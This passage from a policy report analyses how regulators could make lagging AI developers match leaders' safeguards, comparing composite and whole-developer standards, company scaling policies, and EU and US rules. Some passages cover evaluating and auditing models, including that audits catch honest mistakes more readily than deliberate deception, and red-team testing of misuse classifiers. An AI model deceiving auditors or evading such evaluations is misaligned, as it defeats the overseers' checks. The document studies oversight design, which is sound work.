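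People disagree about how big a change this was. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's standard depended on its peers from the start, and outsiders gave the pledge more weight than its wording justified.

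Other companies had also weakened their commitments before Anthropic did. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards between February and August 2025. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified its changes, whereas Anthropic published long explanations for its own. The companies may have influenced each other, or they may all have responded to the same commercial pressure. Either way, a standard based on their policies would have become weaker.

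### What happens when a leader retreats

When a company weakens a safeguard, the composite falls only if that company alone had the highest score for it. If Anthropic abolished its risk executive post, the composite score for that measure would fall from 75% to 25%, the next-highest score. If it dropped its whistleblower protections, the composite score for that measure would stay at 90% because G42 also scores 90%.

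The whole-developer standard can fall in several areas at once. Suppose B loses two points in every area of the worked example, going from 6, 9 and 5 to 4, 7 and 3. C then becomes the best developer.

| Standard | Before B retreats | After B retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 9, 9, 9 (total 27) | 9, 7, 9 (total 25) |
| Profile match | 6, 9, 5 | 4, 6, 9 |
| Total match | 20 | 19 |

The profile match becomes less strict on weight security and misuse classifiers but much stricter on evaluation access. A laggard that had spent a year copying B's classifiers would have worked on the wrong safeguard. The total match falls by only one point, less than the composite does, because C was close behind. If the runner-up had been far behind, the total match could have fallen by up to six points.

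Neither standard offers much protection when the leaders retreat together. If A, B and C all lost two points in every area, the composite would fall from 27 to 21 and the total match from 20 to 14. A composite that includes smaller companies might hold up better after the four retreats on pausing, but only if one of those companies still had a firm pledge, and that company might have given up little by making it.

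### Standards that may rise but not fall

A regulator could prevent this by never lowering a standard. After B's retreat, the composite would stay at 9, 9 and 9, and B would have to regain the two points in misuse classifiers and make up its other shortfalls. The total match would stay at 20, although no developer would still meet it. That isn't unfair to B, which has already shown it can reach 20.

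US water pollution law has had a rule like this since 1987. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory's renewed discharge permit generally can't have looser limits than the old one, with exceptions for technical mistakes and for new information that would have justified a looser limit originally.

A rule without exceptions would make mistakes permanent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some of the weaker promises may reflect what companies learned about badly designed commitments. According to Zvi, Karnofsky considers Anthropic's earlier strategy of making specific commitments a mistake. Safeguards also go out of date, and a test useful for last year's models may waste evaluators' time on this year's.

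A regulator could lower a requirement if the developer showed that the measure didn't work or that another gave at least as much protection. Competitors doing less would not be a good enough reason. Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force for a voluntary pledge, but much less against a rule that binds all the competitors. The difficult case is a foreign developer that the regulator can't reach, because a strict rule at home might help the less careful company.

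Making every advance permanent would also strengthen the ratchet effect, because a leader would know it could never undo an expensive experiment. A trial period would help. A developer could try a new safeguard for a year, publish the results and drop it if it failed. The regulator would add the safeguard to the standard only after the trial.

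## What current AI rules and company policies compare developers with

No major AI rule or company policy clearly requires a lagging developer to match either the best safeguard in each area or the best developer overall. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 refer to industry-accepted practices, which may be less demanding than either standard. Company policies mention competitors mostly to explain when the company might accept weaker safeguards. Anthropic's policy comes closest because it contains a limited version of each standard.

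### Best practice and the state of the art in the EU

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk". According to *AI Act Documents*, the core of that definition is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a company's competitors help determine whether the duties apply to it.

The duties are binding even though the Code is voluntary, so a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

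The European Commission presents the Code's Safety and Security chapter as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art" practices. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms for a high standard. Best practice is what is "accepted amongst providers", while the state of the art goes beyond that to the forefront of research, governance and technology.

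Both terms apply to individual measures and methods, so the benchmark could resemble a composite, with one company supplying the best encryption and another the best test for dangerous capabilities. But the definition of best practice doesn't specify what "accepted" means. Suppose only Developer A requires two people to approve every access to its model weights. Its competitors may all agree that this is the safest method but not use it because it slows their researchers down. If "accepted" means agreed to work best, A's method is best practice and its competitors fall short, but if it means generally adopted, the method doesn't count until more companies use it.

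The state of the art could be stricter than a composite, because it can include a method that no company uses yet, such as a new test from a university. The chapter applies the term to a developer's safety framework and model evaluations. How strong the safeguards must be depends more on the risk than on the state of the art. For weight security, each company names the attackers it intends to stop, taking its models' capabilities into account. It must also justify its judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. Competitors' methods may inform that judgment, but their level of protection doesn't determine how strong the company's safeguards must be.

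The Code also allows direct comparisons between models. A company may skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already met the Code's requirements. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison depends on benchmark results and similarities in features such as architecture. A company with a model that qualifies can also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

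A lagging company could rarely use a leading competitor's model for this comparison, because companies usually know enough only about how their own models work. In practice, the provision mostly lets a company avoid repeating work when a new model is much like its last one. It doesn't require companies to catch up with competitors, and two similar models from one company may both have weaker safeguards than a competitor's.

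### Industry precedents for the Code's measures

*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defended the Code's measures with something close to composite reasoning. It searched documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in the 16 safety and security commitments of the Code's third draft. For most measures, it found passages from at least five companies.

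The precedents for different measures could come from different companies, and the researchers did not ask whether any single company had adopted every measure. But five precedents are much better evidence than the one that a composite benchmark needs, since a practice that five companies describe is unlikely to depend on one firm's unusual infrastructure. A relevant passage may still describe a weaker practice than the measure in the draft. The researchers also said they took no position on what the Code should require, so their work doesn't show that the drafters chose measures because companies already had them.

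GovAI makes the broader claim that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If lawmakers took one provision from Anthropic and another from OpenAI, the resulting law would be a composite, but its requirements would be fixed. They would stay the same the next year even if one company had improved on an item, so a leading company could experiment without raising the legal standard for everyone else.

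### Industry consensus and reasonable care in US law

SB 53 requires a developer to explain only how it "approaches" industry-consensus best practices, so a company could probably comply by saying that it reviews them every year and adopts the ones it finds suitable. The company must then follow the framework it has published, so the main comparison is between what it promised and what it did.

Matching the consensus is also easier than matching the best. In the worked example, suppose a level of protection counts as consensus once three of the four developers reach it. The consensus levels are then 4 in weight security, 5 in misuse classifiers and 4 in evaluation access, or 13 points in total. A, B and C already meet all three. D would need 4 more points, compared with 11 under a profile match and 18 under the composite. The EU's definition of best practice would have a similar effect if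 "accepted" meant "generally adopted".

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, and lawmakers dropped the ban. The amended Act, due to take effect in January 2027, relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Like SB 53, it doesn't name a best developer or safeguard for others to match.

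Courts may still have to decide what counts as reasonable care if someone sues a developer for negligence. They have long treated industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found that two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm were unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, which could have picked up the weather warnings. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

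The court asked whether a careful owner would have had one particular safeguard, not which tug company was safest overall. It didn't hold that a device becomes compulsory as soon as one company installs it, so its approach is closer to HSE's than to a strict composite.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to comparing whole developers. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing critical harm. One factor in judging that care was whether a developer's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. That wording could have let strong classifiers offset weak security, as a rule that developers match each other's overall safety does. But the protocol only had to compare well with those of similar developers, and the bill didn't say it had to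 equal the best.

### The White House Accord's minimum standards

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for four layers of protection:

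- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

None of the layers involves a comparison with competitors. A company with modest controls that work as intended might satisfy its auditor, even if another signatory's controls are much stronger.

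The competing companies have separately promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

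The signatories could limit those standards to the controls that everyone already has. In the worked example, the minimum scores would then be 3, 4 and 2, which are D's own scores, so nobody would have to improve. Or each company could contribute its strongest control, which would make the minimum a composite.

The first outcome seems more likely, because the result affects every company and each can legally refuse. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". The wording of the minimum could still matter later, since the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

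### Amodei's proposed law and the "Race to the Top"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has outlined a law that would go further than the accord. The law's five principles, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. As outlined, these are direct duties for developers and don't depend on which developer has the best safeguards.

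The essay's account of how good practices spread is closer to a composite benchmark. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". A competitor can copy one practice without copying the rest of Anthropic's approach. If different companies led on different practices and everyone copied the best, they would all move towards the composite without any legal duty to do so.

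The evidence for this is one chief executive's experience of recruiting, and the effect depends on outsiders noticing the practice. A job candidate can easily find out whether a company lets independent evaluators work in its offices, but not how well it protects its model weights, so competition for staff probably encourages visible safeguards more than secret ones.

The proposal on evaluators shows how one company's practice could become a legal minimum. Anthropic first committed to giving evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei now wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators. Such a law could reduce risk across the industry. It would also cost Anthropic less than competitors that had not started, because it already has such a programme.

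### Anthropic's commitments to match its competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes both a whole-developer commitment and a commitment on individual safeguards. Both are in an appendix to version 3.4, which took effect in July.

Under the whole-developer commitment, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture" of its competitors and delay development and deployment until it can. This is closest to a total match, because "overall" lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. The policy doesn't explain how to add up a competitor's safeguards or how to compare Anthropic with several competitors that have different strengths.

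The commitment applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if AI progress became twice as fast, probably because AI was doing the research. Even then, the commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

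A separate rule applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. Anthropic must then make a strong case for safety by its own standards, and delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The comparison is about capabilities, and competitors' safeguards don't affect what Anthropic has to show.

Anthropic's commitment on individual safeguards, called "general upleveling", isn't limited to highly capable models. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has implemented a measure that reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's own version, and Anthropic can implement it at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost". Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match or exceed the measure's performance, possibly by a different method, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. The benchmark is therefore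 a composite of competitors' individual safeguards, limited by effort and cost.

In the worked example, if the conditions for both commitments hold, the whole-developer commitment would require nothing more of B, because B already has the highest total. General upleveling would still require B to try to match A's weight security and C's evaluation access, provided the costs were comparable. But only falling behind on the total could force B to delay a model.

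Under this limit, Anthropic compares what a measure would cost it with what the measure cost its competitor, whereas the gross disproportion test weighs a measure's cost against the risk it removes. A measure that would cost Anthropic three times as much as it cost the competitor could therefore fall outside the commitment, however much harm it would prevent.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic was keeping either commitment. Amazon's higher score for weight security, for example, reflects only written promises, while the commitment depends on what a competitor has implemented. Anthropic accepts that it often won't know whether a commitment applies and will have to use its judgment. Its policy provides for an outside compliance review about once a year, but the review covers procedures, not substantive outcomes.

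California's SB 53 may not help much either. Anthropic says it handles the law's specific requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't automatically breach the framework that the state enforces.

### Clauses that allow weaker safeguards

Most competitor clauses let a company do less when its rivals have weaker safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its policy, for example, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic replaced that version with a rewritten policy in February 2026.

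The current policy still allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly through a related argument, "marginal risk analysis", which holds that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic uses this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, its risk report must compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and the company's efforts to secure government action. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

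OpenAI's April 2025 framework more explicitly permits the company to adjust its requirements. The permission applies to the capability area in which a competitor's system is dangerous, such as biology or hacking. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor has done and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

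Suppose B had this clause in the worked example, and D released a dangerous model. If the other conditions held, B could lower its misuse classifier score from 9 to just above D's 4. The clause uses a weaker company's score as a lower limit, and it doesn't require D to do anything.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was less specific. In it, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted "similar protocols", because some protections do little for society unless everyone has them. The phrase could refer to competitors' whole policies or to particular safeguards, and the company kept the decision for itself.

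The danger thresholds in Meta's 2025 framework depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the company's threat scenarios. If a competitor had already released a model that gave the same help, Meta's model might not count as unique and so might not trigger the strongest response. This test compared what models could do, and competitors' safeguards mattered only because they affected whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Google DeepMind and Meta have both since updated their frameworks.

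There is a reasonable argument for such permissions. If B's classifier turns away 100 would-be attackers a year and all of them can get equally good help from D, the classifier prevents very little harm, while its false alarms still inconvenience honest users. But if D's model is too weak to help 30 of them, B's classifier still stops those 30. A company that wants to weaken its safeguards therefore has to know how capable the competitor's model is and how easily attackers could switch to it. It also has a commercial reason to assume they would all switch.

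These clauses wouldn't make D improve if all its competitors had stronger safeguards. D couldn't cite weaker competitors to justify lowering its safeguards further, but it could leave them where they are. To make D improve, a rule has to set a target that D doesn't yet meet and require D to meet it.

The table compares the main instruments. Where a company has updated its policy since 2025, the entry describes the dated version.

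| Instrument | Unit of comparison | Binding force | Closer standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: best practice and state of the art | Individual measures and methods | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Composite, unless "accepted" means general adoption |
| EU Code: "similarly safe or safer" | One model with another, usually from the same company | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Neither |
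| California's SB 53 | A developer's conduct with its own framework, which must address industry consensus | Binding | Neither; consensus may be lower than both |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Mainly a developer's conduct with its own framework | Binding from January 2027 | Neither |
| White House Accord | A developer's controls with their intended purpose; joint minimum standards due in January | Voluntary | Open until the companies write the standards |
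| Amodei's proposed law | Each developer with direct duties | Proposal only | Neither |
| Anthropic, July 2026: overall risk reduction | Whole developers | Company commitment, backed by delay | Whole-developer standard, as a total match |
| Anthropic, July 2026: general upleveling | Individual safeguards | Company commitment to make an effort | Composite with a cost limit |
| Anthropic, July 2026: marginal risk analysis | Capabilities and safeguards of competing developers | Company policy, with board and trust approval if it plays a major role | Neither; can support going ahead despite high risk |
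| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards in one capability area | Company policy | Neither; permits weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations' protocols | Company policy | Neither; permits weaker safeguards |
| Meta, 2025 | A model with what is already available | Company policy | Neither; can make a danger threshold harder to reach |

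## Standards that combine the two

A regulator can combine the two standards so that a lagging developer must improve in every area without having to match every leader at once. None of the five combinations below is a finished proposal for AI, and the closest working versions come mostly from other fields, such as car safety ratings and military contracts. The table applies each combination to the four invented developers. Scores are in the order weight security, misuse classifiers and evaluation access, and the last four columns show how many points each developer would have to add.

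| Standard | Requirement | A (9, 5, 4) | B (6, 9, 5) | C (4, 6, 9) | D (3, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best score in each area | 6, 6, 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| That floor plus a total | 6, 6, 5 and a total of 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Composite with exceptions | 9, 7, 7, if the regulator grants two invented exceptions | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Composite for weight security, total match for the rest | 9, then 15 in any mix | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
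| Composite as a target with a deadline | 6, 9, 5 now and 9, 9, 9 later | 5, then 4 | 0, then 7 | 5, then 3 | 11, then 7 |

### The second-best score in each area

Under this rule, each developer must match the second-highest score in every area. B already does, so the combination is clearly possible.

The rule's main advantage is that a single developer can't raise the requirement much by exaggerating. If A falsely claimed a 10 in weight security, the composite would rise to 10, but the second-best score would stay at 6. When only one developer exaggerates, the second-highest reported score can't exceed the best score among the others. Two developers would have to exaggerate in the same area to raise the requirement above what anyone has achieved.

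Using the second-highest score also reduces the effect of honest scoring errors. In the earlier example of twelve equally good companies, that score would be about 11 points too high on average, compared with 16 for the highest.

Using SaferAI's scores, the requirement for weight security would fall from 74% to 49%, but the requirement for whistleblower protection wouldn't change because two companies share the top score for it.

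The weakness of this rule is that a breakthrough doesn't raise the floor until another developer copies it. Suppose all four developers must meet the floor. A moves to 9, 6 and 5, C to 6, 6 and 9, and D to 6, 6 and 5. The second-best scores are still 6, 6 and 5, so repeating the comparison every year changes nothing. A leader could make its safeguard compulsory for everyone else by licensing it to one friendly competitor. The other companies could keep the floor low by agreeing not to copy the leader.

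The rule can also be lax when there are few developers. If A and D were the only two, the second-best scores would be D's own, so D would not have to do anything. Ofwat's benchmark for water costs is the fourth of 17 companies, which is in the top quarter of the industry. The second of nine developers is also in the top quarter, but the second of four is only in the top half.

It is not obvious how far below the leader a benchmark should be. Ofwat originally used the boundary of the top quarter, then moved to the fourth-ranked company because it thought the old benchmark was no longer demanding enough. According to the consultancy Oxera, the CMA worried in an earlier case involving Bristol Water that even the top-quarter benchmark might overstate inefficiency, and used an average one instead.

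A second-best floor isn't always achievable either. If B had 3 instead of 5 in evaluation access, the floor would be 6, 6 and 4, and none of the four developers would meet it. Anglian Water has proposed reducing this risk in its own industry by basing targets partly on how companies perform across several commitments together over several years. An AI regulator could at least check that one developer meets the whole floor, and lower it if none does.

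The regulator needs reliable scores for the top few companies in each area, but it doesn't need estimates of cost or risk. Producing these scores is still a lot of work if the areas are narrow. Stelling and colleagues made 780 separate judgments just to score documents.

### A floor plus a total

The second standard keeps the floor of 6, 6 and 5 and adds B's total of 20. D needs 11 more points, the same as under a total match or a profile match. Eight must go toward reaching the floor and the other three can go anywhere, so D could finish with 9, 6 and 5, or with 7, 7 and 6. But it can't leave its weights easy to steal, as a total match allows, or copy B's strengths and weaknesses exactly, as a profile match requires.

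Europe's main car safety rating works similarly. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores each car in four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. Once the scheme is fully phased in, a car will need 80% in every area for five stars. Euro NCAP calls this the "worst score principle". It also calculates a weighted total but uses it only to choose the best cars of the year.

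Euro NCAP lets a car use up to five surplus points in one area to make up a shortfall in an adjacent one, so 85% in crash avoidance could make up for 76% in safe driving but not 74%. One reason it gives is that technologies in adjacent areas can address similar crashes. By that reasoning, an AI regulator might let strong refusal training offset a slightly weak misuse classifier, since both stop the same requests, but it would have much less reason to let evaluation access offset weight security.

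A developer can meet the floor for an area and still have serious weaknesses within it. The BMW iX3 scored 86% for crash protection and got five stars, although it scored only 17% for protecting the pelvis of a pedestrian or cyclist. The motoring magazine Autotouring quotes Euro NCAP as explaining that other parts of the crash protection score had to compensate. Similarly, D could reach 6 in weight security through excellent encryption despite poor staff vetting.

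D could also improve only the model that inspectors look at. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit can find a company's flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier internal or custom version. The regulator therefore needs scores that cover all of a developer's important models. It also needs to weight the areas, which the second-best rule alone doesn't require. D would lobby for heavy weights on the areas where it could most easily gain its last three points.

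### The composite with exceptions

The third standard starts at 9, 9 and 9 and removes whatever a developer shows to be impossible in combination or grossly disproportionate in cost. Suppose the regulator accepts that nobody can combine 9 in weight security with more than 7 in evaluation access, and that the last two points in misuse classifiers would cost far more than they are worth. The requirement becomes 9, 7 and 7, and D has to add 14 points instead of 18. C would have to give up two points of evaluation access as it raised its weight security, so the regulator should be sure that the exchange makes the public safer.

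A combined standard addresses the two best objections to a composite, that it may be impossible and that it may waste money. But a combined standard is more complicated, and two developers with similar scores may have different duties. It also needs more information than any of the other four, including what each measure costs, how much risk it removes, and how competitors have avoided the conflict. The nearest example in AI is Anthropic's commitment to match competitors' more effective measures where the cost is similar, but Anthropic decides for itself when the commitment applies.

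A developer could exploit the exceptions by building its systems so that two safeguards conflict, or by claiming so many conflicts that the regulator can't examine them all. If the developer is excused while each claim is pending, it gains from every delay. The regulator could limit this by excusing the developer only for a fixed period, and by ending an exception for everyone as soon as any developer combines the two safeguards.

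### A strict rule where failures can't be offset

The fourth standard requires the best score any developer has in each area where strength elsewhere can't make up for a failure. For the remaining areas, it requires the highest combined score that any one developer has. If weight security is the only strict area, D must reach A's 9 there and C's combined 15 in the other two. D could divide those 15 points however it liked, but neither area could fall below 5 because scores stop at 10.

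Weight security belongs in the strict group because good filters don't help once a thief has the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a company may protect its public product well while leaving its weights and training systems exposed. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

Euro NCAP has two rules of this kind. A car that reaches the five-star threshold in every area gets only four stars if a crash test shows the worst level of protection for any part of an occupant's body. A car also gets no points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists unless it has at least half the points for protecting them when it hits them. An AI regulator could similarly give no credit for misuse classifiers until a developer scored at least 6 for weight security. This would stop D from doing the more visible work first and leaving its weights exposed, and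 the regulator wouldn't have to find out which developer was best.

The full version of the fourth standard does require that, in the area where public evidence is weakest. A quick inspection wouldn't be enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of one system, which typically takes a few weeks to a few months. The second takes at least several months and also covers the company's wider practices, using staff interviews and records of past incidents. Even at the second level, auditors are more likely to catch honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

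Developers would also argue over which areas belong in the strict group. There is a good case for including misuse classifiers, since nobody can undo the help a model has given to someone making a biological weapon. But if misuse classifiers joined weight security in that group, evaluation access would be the only area left outside it. The standard for evaluation access would then be the best score in that area, 9, which would make the overall standard the same as the full composite.

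A developer could escape a strict rule on weight security by publishing its weights. Under the European Commission's chapter, the security duties for a model end once anyone can download its weights, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. That is reasonable as a security rule because there is nothing left to steal. A strict standard for weight security therefore needs a separate rule on when a developer may release its weights.

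### A target with a deadline

Under the fifth standard, every developer must match B's profile of 6, 9 and 5 now and reach the composite of 9, 9 and 9 by a fixed date. D has to add 11 points now and seven more by the deadline. B already meets the first requirement but must also add seven points by the deadline, so even the best developer has to improve its weak areas. If companies discover a real conflict, the regulator can change the target before it becomes binding.

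Japan's Top Runner programme uses a similar method for energy efficiency. According to an APEC presentation, the government sets a target based on the most efficient product on the market and expected technical progress. Manufacturers then have three to ten years to meet it. The programme compares products on energy efficiency alone, so it doesn't have to combine the strengths of different leaders.

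The International Energy Agency's *Top Runner Programme* explains that a manufacturer has to meet the target only on average across the products it sells in a category, so it can keep selling some inefficient ones. That would be a bad rule for weight security, because five well-guarded models don't make up for a dangerous one that is easy to steal.

Euro NCAP is phasing in its thresholds over two years. The iX3 scored 73% for safe driving, which was enough for five stars in 2026 and would be enough in 2027. The threshold then rises to 80%, so the same scores would earn the car four stars.

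US military contractors can have much shorter deadlines. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets security requirements for companies that handle sensitive government information. According to the security firm TrustedSec, a contractor can get a conditional status if it scores at least 80% overall and meets certain requirements that can't be postponed. It must then meet the rest within 180 days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* don't allow any postponement at the lowest CMMC level.

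Six months is reasonable for known fixes such as encryption, but probably too short for an untried combination of AI safeguards. CMMC is also still being introduced. According to the consultancy Pivot Point Security, the second phase is suspended, and outside assessments at the middle level are voluntary in the meantime.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar for AI audits, with the lowest level of assurance as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Because it describes the baseline as the peak of current practice in AI, every developer would have to match the best existing audits straight away, and the most advanced companies would have to go further. For audits, this is stricter than the fifth standard.

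The main drawback of waiting is that D can stay at 6 in weight security for years although A has shown that 9 is possible. Developers could also do little until the deadline approaches and then argue together that the target is infeasible, as happened with California's electric cars. The regulator would need evidence of progress every year and could set binding interim steps. Without them, the target might become little more than a non-binding goal, like the safety goals GovAI describes in Anthropic's policy.

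### When a different safeguard counts as equal

Any of these standards can let D use a different safeguard if D shows that the substitute achieves the same result. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a regulator could let developers choose their own ways to assess and reduce risk, and use their safety cases to judge whether they had done enough. The European Commission's chapter goes a little further, saying that if a company achieves equal or better results more efficiently by other means, others should consider adopting its method.

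Misuse classifiers are relatively easy to compare with alternatives. Suppose D wants to rely on stronger refusal training and checks on who its users are, instead of copying B's classifier. The UK's AI Security Institute outlines a suitable method in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. Testers attack the safeguards and estimate how much effort getting past them takes. The developer then combines this with evidence about the model's abilities and likely attackers to estimate how much misuse the safeguards prevent. D and B could both use this process with the same testers.

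D would need a large test, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two safeguards are equal. Suppose testers make 200 independent attempts against each company, and 10 (5%) get past B's safeguards while 12 (6%) get past D's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from D being about 3.5 percentage points better to about 5.5 worse, so D's safeguards might let through twice as many attacks as B's. With 5,000 attempts against each company and the same success rates, the interval would run from D being 0.1 points worse to 1.9 points worse. A regulator that had decided in advance to tolerate a difference of two points could then accept D's safeguards as equivalent.

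Even 5,000 attempts may be weak evidence if many are variations on the same trick. The regulator would also need to compare how many harmless requests each company refuses, and repeat the tests when attackers find new methods. Otherwise, D could pass with strict settings and relax them afterwards.

For weight security, a regulator could give partial credit for a safeguard that a company hasn't fully proved. Under the CMMC scoring rules in the eCFR, the online version of US federal regulations, a contractor with no encryption loses five points, while one that uses encryption without the required government validation loses three. Partial credit is a practical way to treat a plausible alternative, as long as the lost points still prevent the company from passing where the risk is serious.

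### Why outside evaluation is harder to replace

Outside evaluation is harder to replace because part of its value comes from the evaluators' independence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, outsiders can help confirm a company's safety claims, use independent methods and add expertise (*FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025). D could get more expertise by hiring a larger internal team, but that team would still be checking its own employer's work.

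It is also hard to show that an internal team finds as much. Charnock and colleagues emphasise the risk of false negatives, where testers don't detect a model's dangerous ability. Testers can count the attacks that get past a classifier, but nobody knows how many dangerous abilities both teams missed in an evaluation.

A regulator could estimate that number by having both teams test the same system. If D's team finds 20 flaws and outsiders find 15, with 10 found by both, D's team has found two-thirds of the outsiders' flaws. If the two teams' findings are independent, D's team has probably found about two-thirds of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. But if the teams look in the same places, they will have more flaws in common and the estimate will be too low. The comparison also requires D to allow the outside evaluation,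 so D can't use this method to justify refusing one from the start.

The regulator could instead plant known faults in a test system and count how many of them D's team finds. This would test the team's skill, but not whether the team would report an embarrassing result just before a profitable release.

The European Commission's chapter requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

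Developers can have more freedom over how outsiders do their work. D could provide a secure room instead of remote access, or choose different evaluators from C, as long as the evaluators confirm that they can run the same tests and report what they find. That would let D protect its systems in its own way while leaving the judgment to people who don't work for it.
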